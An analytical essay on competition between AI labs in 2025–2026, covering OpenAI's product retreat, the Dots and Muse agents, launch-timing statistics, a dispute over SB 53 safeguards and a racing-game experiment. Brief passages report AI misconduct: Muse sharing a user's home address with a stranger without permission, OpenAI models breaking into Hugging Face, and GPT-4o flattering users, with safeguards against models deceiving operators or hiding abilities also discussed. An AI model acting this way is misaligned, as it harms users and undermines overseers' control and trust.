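Hardware was the exception to this retreat, and Altman quickly denied rumours that OpenAI would give it up. Court filings showed, however, that the first device would not ship before February 2027. In November 2026 OpenAI was fighting Apple in court over hardware secrets. MacRumors describes a countersuit that accuses Apple of taking confidential files through a worker who had spent six months at OpenAI. Because customers cannot yet buy the device, it uses few of the chips that Codex needs, so OpenAI could keep the project without giving up much elsewhere.

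### The departures

In early April Simo went on medical leave, and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the product organisation. Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, and Kate Rouch stepped down as chief marketing officer to recover from cancer. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* also reports that Simo had just announced the purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show. The purchase seems a clear example of a side quest, and it came less than a month after her speech.

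Simo left her post altogether in July because her illness had worsened, and became an adviser. Platformer lists other leaders who left in 2026, including Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer. Simo and Rouch left for medical reasons, so their departures are poor evidence that staff had rejected the new plan or that it had failed. But the plan did lose its most public advocate when Simo left.

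### Anthropic's narrower range

Anthropic never made an image or video generator. It sold Claude mainly to businesses, which supplied 80% of its revenue as of January 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by eMarketer. Without a video feed, Anthropic didn't have to divert chips from Claude Code, deal with viral clips of dead celebrities or unwind a deal with Disney.

But Anthropic did follow Google and OpenAI into research assistants, and it followed OpenAI into health within days. It mostly avoided products that needed a different kind of model. Research and health assistants both run on Claude, so improvements to Claude help both. A video generator would have needed its own research team, training runs and a great many chips, and it would have helped little with writing software.

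It is less clear whether this explains Anthropic's success. Anthropic also released a strong coding agent almost three months before Codex, and businesses might have chosen it even if the company had also sold a video app. Anthropic had less to lose by ignoring consumers because its audience was far smaller than ChatGPT's. Google did well during the same period with a very wide range of products. eMarketer cites estimates from Apptopia, an app research company, that Gemini's share of daily chatbot users worldwide rose from 9% to 25% in six months. Google offers video and image generation and a browser, and it has advertising income to pay for them. Offering many products was most dangerous for OpenAI because it was short of both chips and cash.

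### Muse and Dots

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that can book travel, send email, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf. Meta limited it to adults in the United States, a more careful start than it had given its companion chatbots (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Ten days later, Muse was the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

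OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on 29 September at its annual developer conference. Each has a cloud computer and can work across more than 4,000 apps. Customers can ask a Dot to follow a project or prepare for an appointment, and it checks with them when it needs approval. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, called the launch "an answer to Meta's Muse", and Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, also presented it as a rival.

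Dots shows the usual signs of being another side quest. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) compares it with Simo's warning and notes that voice commands failed on stage, that most ChatGPT users could not try it, and that text messaging and teams of agents were still to come. Dots was one of more than twenty products that OpenAI launched that day, including a shared workspace for documents, spreadsheets and slides that could one day compete with Google's.

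Simo might have disagreed. Her 2025 essay *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* argued that the real breakthrough would be assistants that understand people's goals and help without waiting for a prompt. By July 2026, before Grok Bot or Muse existed as a product, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core products, had told the Financial Times that the company wanted to build "your own personal agent", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent OpenClaw, in February. So OpenAI had been moving toward a product like Dots for at least a year.

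Muse could still have changed the product or its timing. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta's Muse* describes OpenAI as working to counter Grok Bot but undecided about Muse. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, guesses that OpenAI was already working on an agent, knew that Meta and SpaceXAI would soon launch theirs, and aimed at both because it could not choose between them. Siegler thinks this would explain why Dots have cute, colourful faces but do office work. This is only a guess, but it fits The Information's report.

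It is unclear whether OpenAI rushed Dots. An OpenAI source said in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) that teams had worked long hours in the preceding weeks, which suggests they were short of time. The same source said OpenAI had frozen almost all other major launches for two weeks to release everything at the conference, so some of the products may have been ready early and held for the conference.

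The day before the event, OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers were worried about its behaviour, and ran Dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). When GPT-4o's testers asked for more time in 2024, Murati told them that the date could not change. OpenAI kept to its date this time too, but left out the model that had not passed. There is no public account of OpenAI cutting or overruling any tests of Dots. The failed demonstration is evidence of an unfinished feature, and OpenAI did limit what the agents could do. For example, a dot that researches something on its own initiative can only read, not send messages or change anything in a connected app.

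Meta released its Muse agent faster and more widely, and had a harder time. Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over. Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop, saying that the agent did not identify itself properly. Neither problem proves that Meta hurried, but both reached many more people than they would have if Meta had started with a few thousand paying customers.

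### Did focusing help?

OpenAI kept to part of its plan: Sora and Atlas were gone, and business revenue grew. But the number of product categories hardly fell. OpenAI introduced a personal finance service in ChatGPT in May 2026, two months after the meeting, and opened Health in ChatGPT in July, after the limited release in January. In September it was still improving ChatGPT's image tools. Shopping also came back in another form, because a dot can buy things if its owner approves. OpenAI had mainly stopped making products that used a lot of computing power and earned little.

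OpenAI narrowed its focus in response to a rival, not from the kind of settled purpose that should let a company ignore a competitor's new video feed. In 2025 it had built a feed like TikTok's and a browser to compete with Chrome. In 2026 it concentrated on coding and business customers because Anthropic was winning there. This was still imitation, though in Lieberman and Asaba's terms it could be imitation for information, since Anthropic's revenue was good evidence of what customers would pay for.

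A company that competes in fewer product categories faces fewer rival launches. Suppose that in any week a rival has a 10% chance of launching something notable in a given category, independently of the other categories. A company in six categories will see at least one such launch in about 47% of weeks, compared with 19% for a company in two. Managers at the company with fewer categories therefore have fewer occasions to move people and chips around.

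Each alarm matters more to a company with fewer products, however. In game B of the earlier example, a lab that waited while its rival launched got 4 points, and launching early became the better choice once the chance of a rival's launch, *p*, passed 25%. A lab that has given up its other products and depends on this one might get only 1 point if it is late. Waiting is then worth 10 − 9*p* points on average and launching is still worth 9 − 2*p*, so launching is better once *p* passes one seventh, or about 14%. If both labs heard a rumour and put the chance at 20%, the focused lab would launch early and the broader one would still wait.

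Leaving a market also gives a rival room to enter. Siegler argues that OpenAI was giving up the consumer market it had dominated to pursue Anthropic's customers, and that Meta was glad to take it. This probably overstates the loss, since Altman claimed 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT at the September conference. But within weeks of Muse's success, OpenAI had its own personal agent. On the day OpenAI announced Dots for professionals, Meta connected Muse to tools for small businesses, so each company was moving towards the other's customers.

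OpenAI handled the cost of Dots differently from the cost of Sora, whose app it had let people use for free even though each video cost the company money. It gave Dots first to business customers and to subscribers paying $100 a month or more, and its head of consumer products, Adam Fry, said in November that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending simpler tasks to new, cheaper models. One of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measure. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to people who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The company had little choice but to limit costs, because it expected to use up $45 billion in cash that year and was struggling to raise more. By the time of the wider release, Muse had been free to anyone in the United States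 for almost three months, a lead that OpenAI had accepted until it could afford to compete.

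## GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex: were launch dates set by rivals?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Google released Gemini 3. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A frontier lab's other products run on its main models, so it has more reason to hurry a model than a browser or a video feed. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI brought GPT-5.2's date forward because of Gemini 3, though a senior executive denied it. In February, the only reported change of plan moved a release by minutes, and the more serious dispute was about safeguards.

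### The code red over Gemini 3

Soon after its release on 18 November, Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The following week Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", according to Goldman. On 1 December he sent the memo declaring a code red.

In the memo, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal article on GPT-4o's training, which Low reproduces at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025).

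The pause was only partial. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Disney announced a deal to put its characters into Sora. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health midway through the eight weeks. By early February, its plan to put ads in ChatGPT was public, and Anthropic mocked it in Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI didn't make its larger retreat from side projects until March.

Altman later told Time that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). But ten days after the memo, he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less "than we feared", according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

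Altman defended the code red, saying it was "good to be paranoid" and that he expected to declare one once or twice a year for a long time, according to Windows Central. OpenAI had already declared one in early 2025 over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model did well on benchmarks. Fortune (2025) cites someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking who said Altman treats a competitive threat like a pandemic, to be fought before it spreads. A company that acts before it can measure a threat will sometimes respond to launches that would have done it little harm.

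The memo also affected how OpenAI trained its models. Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena. User signals include people's choices between pairs of answers, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o flatter users. The Journal reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that problem and could now get the large rise in daily use that such data offered. A spokeswoman said the company balanced users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

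That may be true, and a lab can learn from what people prefer. But the memo gave staff a reason to weight users' approval more heavily just when a rival led a ranking that measures it. This could affect safety even if no launch date changed.

### The date of GPT-5.2

Several reports say that OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward. 9to5Mac relayed a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that the model was due on 9 December, sooner than expected. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* put the original date later in December and attributed the change to the code red. According to the Journal, some employees asked for a later release to improve the model, but executives overruled them.

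Simo gave a different account on launch day, saying the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not the reason it was coming out that week. OpenAI had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months, and business customers, including Notion, Box and Zoom, had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that the model must therefore have been complete before Altman declared the code red.

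Kahn's point rules out the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in ten days to answer Google, but it doesn't show when the company planned to release the model. A lab can have a working model in November, intend to improve it until just before Christmas, and then decide to launch on December 11. Simo's denial does conflict with TechRadar's report about the cause. The reports are more convincing here because Altman had promised in his memo that a new reasoning model would come the following week and said that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

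If the original date was also in December, OpenAI moved the launch by less than three weeks. This makes GPT-5.2 a rushed launch, though probably a mild case. The Journal reports that employees wanted time to improve the model, but not that they considered it unsafe or that anyone cut a safety test. With GPT-4o, staff had complained about having too few days for safety testing.

Simo also denied that the release was rushed and said GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models on self-harm and emotional reliance, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI postponed its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 because it was still working out how to identify teenagers without misidentifying adults. OpenAI was therefore willing to miss an announced date, at least for a feature it didn't need to answer Gemini 3.

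### Fifteen minutes in February

OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on Thursday, 5 February 2026, at the end of a hostile week. On Monday OpenAI had released a Codex app for Mac, and on Wednesday Anthropic had shown its commercials mocking ChatGPT's advertising. On Thursday, according to Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026), OpenAI launched Frontier, a service for businesses that use agents. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a few hours later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour after that.

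Accounts differ on how far apart the two launches were. Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) describes the models as appearing within minutes of each other. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* says that OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide exactly with Anthropic's, but it wrongly gives the day as Wednesday, which makes it unreliable on the exact timing.

In the most specific account, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic moved its release up by 15 minutes. If so, Anthropic changed its time despite usually having the more cautious reputation. OpenAI kept to its planned time, though it may have chosen that day because it knew Anthropic's plans.

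Launch plans are hard to keep secret because labs brief reporters and let business customers test models in advance, and many of those customers buy from more than one lab. Neither company has explained how it chose the launch date.

Fifteen minutes is far too short to affect a safety test. Anthropic could gain only attention, and it may not have gained much. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) noted that Anthropic had published comparisons between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These were out of date almost at once. Latent Space's *[AINews] OpenAI and Anthropic go to war* (2026) said that Anthropic won the day's publicity with its many announcements, while OpenAI won on most benchmarks. It also argued that the timing could not be a coincidence.

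### How many launches coincide by chance

Launches fall on the same day by chance more often than people might expect. If AI companies made 62 major launches a year, spread randomly over 250 working days, there would be 1,891 possible pairs of launches (62 × 61 / 2), each with a 1 in 250 chance of sharing a date. On average, about 7.6 pairs a year would coincide even if no company paid attention to another.

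The result depends on what counts as a major launch, and press tallies rarely apply a consistent rule. A dated list by one careful observer is better. Willison keeps one on his blog. He had tagged 192 posts as about model releases by about April 2026 and was still adding to the list in November. But 192 is not a count of major launches, because he uses the same tag for posts about small models that run on a laptop and software for using models.

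Even the date of a release can be ambiguous. Willison wrote that Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model for a group of cyber defenders and made it available to everyone else two weeks later, in November 2026. A tally of releases could reasonably use either date, or both.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, counting numbered versions of their main models is simpler. In the year to early December 2026, OpenAI released at least eight: GPT-5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2. Anthropic released at least six: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. These counts leave out some smaller models and models for selected customers. Eight launches from one company and six from the other make 48 possible pairs, which gives 48 / 250, or about 0.19, same-day pairs a year.

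The number is higher if both companies prefer to launch on the same weekday. They may, since GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out on Thursdays.

| Assumption | Same-day pairs expected in a year |
|---|---|
| 62 launches by all companies, on any working day | 7.6 |
| 8 by OpenAI and 6 by Anthropic, on any working day | 0.19 |
| Twice as many by each of the two, on any working day | 0.77 |
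| 8 by OpenAI and 6 by Anthropic, only on Thursdays | 0.96 |

The same-day release of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex is weak evidence that either company was watching the other. If both companies launched only on Thursdays, they would share roughly one launch date a year by chance.

Longer gaps between launches are even weaker evidence that a rival set the date. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) remarked that GPT-5.5 came just one week after Anthropic's latest model. If Anthropic has six launches a year, about 42 days, or 11.5% of the year, fall within a week after one of them. Eight OpenAI launches a year on random dates would therefore produce about one such case a year.

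Launches within minutes of each other are harder to explain by chance than launches on the same day. If each company picks a random moment in an eight-hour day, two same-day launches have about a 6% chance of falling within 15 minutes of each other. With 0.19 same-day pairs expected per year, the chance of this happening in any year is about 1%. But if both companies launch only on Thursdays between 9 and 11 in the morning, the yearly chance rises to about 20%. Latent Space was probably right that the timing was no accident, but a shared habit of launching at certain times could explain more of it than the newsletter allowed.

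A change of plan is better evidence of a rival's influence than two launches falling close together. Habit can explain why two companies both chose 10:00 on a Thursday, but not why one of them then moved to 9:45. Similarly, the reports that OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward from later in December are better evidence than its release 23 days after Gemini 3.

### California's law and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

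GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The rating meant the model might be good enough at programming to help someone cause serious damage through hacking. Five days after the launch, Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and, by doing so, a new California law.

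The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. California's attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach millions of dollars, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

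SB 53 lets each company write most of its own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described this as a low floor, since a company can change its plan whenever it needs to, but must not violate the plan or lie about it. But the law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, so the exact wording of the plan matters.

The dispute was about two kinds of safeguard. The first stops people from misusing a model, for example by refusing to help a criminal hack a bank. OpenAI had several of these, including automated monitoring and restrictions on who could use the most advanced abilities. The second guards against misalignment, in which the model does something its developer didn't intend, such as deceiving its operators or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said the framework required the second kind for any model with a high cybersecurity rating, and that OpenAI did not appear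 to have it in place at launch.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card it published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

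Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's finding on autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

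That acknowledgement weakens OpenAI's case, even if its reading of the framework is correct. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was treating it as high-risk as a precaution. OpenAI added safeguards against hacking despite this uncertainty, yet when it was also unsure about the model's autonomy, it concluded that safeguards were unnecessary.

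Some of the existing safeguards would have helped in both cases. OpenAI explains in the system card that users of Codex's cloud version can choose which websites the agent may visit for each project. This stops the agent from attacking sites it can't reach, whether the idea came from a criminal or from the model. But the protection depends on the user's settings, unlike a safeguard the developer applies to everyone.

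It is unclear whether competition contributed to the alleged breach. The model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in programming, and a delay would have left Opus 4.6 with the day's news coverage to itself. But OpenAI could have revised an ambiguous sentence in its framework days or weeks before the launch without changing the date. It may not have noticed the problem until staff were writing the system card. As in the review of Bard, the company that wanted to release the product also decided what the rule meant.

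The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in showed that a model's own conduct can be a cybersecurity problem, but it doesn't settle what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

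The following month OpenAI called on California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe but might also benefit from an obstacle to its competitors. A rule that costs every company the same amount is easier for a large company to bear, and it also reduces the advantage a rival could gain by skipping the required work.

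### Safety documents that came late

The Midas Project could complain within days because OpenAI had published its system card on time. Google and xAI did not publish system cards on time for two important models in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, a word it had also used for Bard. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card, and its model card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the Grok 4 release reckless. Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could check that the system card was missing.

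A late model card does not prove that the tests were late. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before publishing anything about it. Google could likewise have finished its tests in March and spent three weeks editing the report. Companies can easily postpone the write-up because customers can use a model without reading about its risks, and delaying only the write-up does not necessarily make the model more dangerous.

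The delay matters because outsiders cannot find errors in tests they haven't seen. If OpenAI had waited as long as xAI to publish, the Midas Project would have learned how OpenAI interpreted the framework only in mid-March. By then businesses would have built GPT-5.3-Codex into their work, and withdrawing it would have been much harder than on the first day. OpenAI had taken even longer to publish GPT-4o's system card.

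Neither Google nor xAI said that a rival had hurried it, and no staff account has linked the missing cards to competition. Competitive pressure is still a plausible cause, since publishing a card can mean holding a finished model until lawyers and managers approve the text. SB 53 has since reduced the incentive to put off the report by requiring developers of frontier models to publish one by the time they deploy a new model. A company that follows the law can no longer gain a few weeks by delaying the report, though the law does not stop it from publishing a thin one on time.

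### The defence of frequent releases

OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI gradually is safer than building in private and surprising the world with one very powerful system. By this reasoning, a short interval between models isn't a sign of haste, because small changes are easier to understand than large ones and, as Microsoft's Kevin Scott had argued about Bing, users find faults that testers miss. At the launch of GPT-5.2, Simo told reporters that OpenAI worked on several versions of its models at a time and was proud of how fast it released them.

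Good evidence supports part of this. Microsoft learned within days of launching its Bing chatbot that long conversations confused it. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update almost immediately, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because the previous version was still available. If OpenAI had combined the update with a year's worth of other changes, it would have had more trouble identifying the cause and would have lost more by reverting.

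The argument works best for faults that users can see quickly. GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 after 97 days, and GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. Users can notice a chatbot's absurd praise within a month, but that may be too short to learn whether it makes lonely people lonelier. By the time researchers have measured an effect that develops slowly in one model, the company may have released two more models that share it.

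Small version numbers can also hide large changes. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares a model's work with that of human experts on professional tasks. GPT-5 matched or beat the experts 38.8% of the time in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time four months later. OpenAI made that change in two releases rather than one, which gave it an extra chance to learn from users, but anyone who compared each model only with its immediate predecessor might have underestimated the total change.

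Frequent releases need more testing, too. If a full round of safety tests takes four weeks, a lab that releases eight models a year needs 32 weeks of testing, compared with four for a lab that releases one. It can reuse some results, automate some tests or hire more people, as OpenAI says it has. Otherwise, its team will spend most of the year testing and have little time to invent tests for new kinds of fault. A code red makes this harder, because a rival's launch can bring the next model forward while the team is still busy with the last one.

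Learning from users is a particularly poor method when the first failure could do serious harm. OpenAI could restore an older version of its chatbot after a newer one flattered users, but nobody can take back data that a hacker has stolen with a model's help. Such hacking was the concern with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it is a reason to find the worst faults before the public has access.

A lab can also widen access to a model gradually. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with business customers first and restricted the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex to users it trusted. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon for two weeks, which gave defenders a chance to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else could use the model to look for them. A company that does this can still announce on the same day as its rival and get most of the publicity without giving everyone an untested model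 at once. It loses some early sales, and the method works only if the company is prepared to extend the restricted period when the first users find something wrong.

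## An experiment on racing and risk-taking

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In an experiment, researchers can at least set the rules and record every move on both sides, whereas after a real launch nobody can find out what the company would have done if its rival had held back. Players tended to copy a rival's risky move, but the evidence that falling behind made them take risks is weaker than the title suggests.

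### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each player then saw the other's choice and how far both had advanced.

A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ended with a probability of 0.2, so players couldn't plan around a known last round. The expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

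Players also earned points in every round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from a rule that the two players divide 4 points according to speed, and each player who chooses Safe loses 1 point. Two Safe players get 2 points each and lose 1. If only one plays Unsafe, that player makes 1.5 of the 2.5 steps and gets 60% of the points, or 2.4. The Safe player gets the other 1.6 and loses 1. Within a single round, Unsafe therefore always earns more than Safe, and two Unsafe players even do better than two Safe ones.

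The reason to play Safe was to reduce the risk of a setback, which took away everything a player had earned in the race, including the prize. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, so someone in the 60% group who played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

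The next table shows what players would earn on average if they never changed their move.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

At 10%, always playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching what they expect of the rival, whether that is constant Safe or constant Unsafe play. In those two cases, fear that the rival will play Unsafe is enough to start a race, as in game B of the two-lab example.

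### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses by putting them on record before collecting data. Preregistration stops researchers from presenting a pattern they happened to find as one they had predicted.

The researchers expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. An earlier theoretical model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. In a short race for a large prize, if unsafe developers are *s* times as fast as safe ones, everyone is better off being safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads by itself only once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, as in the experiment, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At a risk of 60%, which falls between them, unsafe development spreads even though all the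 racers would gain from safety. A risk of 90% is above both thresholds, so safe behaviour should spread.

It wasn't. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

The other preregistered hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

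The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that many people started with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages. But that comparison treats paired players as independent, though they were reacting to each other. The groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In regressions that accounted for both problems, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

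### Copying a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after their predictions were refuted. These exploratory results are weaker evidence, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

They used logistic regression on 2,888 choices by 338 people, starting from the second round, to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a choice while holding the other factors constant. The rival's last move was the strongest and most consistent predictor. Its coefficient in the most detailed regression was 0.607, which is an odds ratio of about 1.8 (*e* raised to the power 0.607). The odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that would raise the chance to about 65%.

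This figure applies to a player whose own last move was Safe. For a player who had just played Unsafe, the same regression implies a rise from 50% to about 73%, though the difference between the two cases could easily be due to chance. A rival's Safe move likewise made a Safe answer more likely.

The size of the effect depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the rival's move raised a 50% chance only to about 57%, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That method may understate the effect, because when two players have already pushed each other into frequent Unsafe play, their baseline includes some of that influence. Neither method establishes causation, since each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

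Players who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this link weakened once the regression included the rest of the race.

### Being behind

On average, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the regressions, however, the effect of being behind depended on what both players had just done. For a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level, the table shows the chance implied by the most detailed regression when that player is one step behind.

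| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 45% |

Being behind was clearly associated with more Unsafe play only after both players had chosen Safe. Even that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship seems to have reversed. In simpler regressions that ignored these combinations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. One reason may be that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who habitually play Unsafe.

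The researchers interpret the effect as fear of falling behind, but the rules allow another explanation. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe without risk and earn more in each round. Even a player who felt no fear would have reason to do this. The researchers asked players for their reasons in a closing survey, but the data they plan to publish will leave out the written answers.

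### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies to explain how risky play could persist. Always Safe and Always Unsafe players ignore their rival. A Conditionally Safe player starts with Safe, then copies the rival's previous move. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe player does the same but starts with Unsafe. The first three strategies come from Han and colleagues' earlier model, and Fernández Domingos and Han added the fourth after seeing how people played.

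In the evolutionary model, simulated players compare their earnings with other players' and tend to adopt the more successful strategy. Occasionally, a player tries a strategy at random. When players reliably copy the more successful strategy, Always Unsafe takes over if the maximum risk is below about 20%. The antisocial version of copying does best between 20% and 60%, and Conditionally Safe does best above 60%.

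Always Safe never wins, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe thereafter finishes half a step ahead, with 110.4 points and only a 10% risk of losing them. That averages 99.4 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

When the risk is high, Conditionally Safe succeeds because losing the race earns more points on average than winning it. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, but keeps 16.6 points for certain. The winner has a 90% chance of losing everything, so winning is worth only 11.8 points on average. A company that lets a rival go first and suffer the accident would be in a similar position, provided that the accident hurts only the rival.

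This version of the model does not match what people did. It predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, where real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make imitation very unreliable. In the version that fits best, a simulated player who meets another earning 50 points more adopts that player's strategy only about 62% of the time. The model shows that copying can keep risky behaviour going, but it is not an independent test of that explanation, because the researchers built it around patterns they had already found.

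### From players to companies

The players decided alone, within two minutes, with a £2 prize at stake. A company's decision involves managers, lawyers and testers, some of whom may object, as some did at Google before Bard's release. That could make a company more careful than a single player, or less careful if the person who decides never has to face the objections.

In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the players had more reason to be careful than a company whose chatbot harms its users. Han and colleagues reported that their theoretical results hold when racers share the damage from a setback, but the racers still bear all of it.

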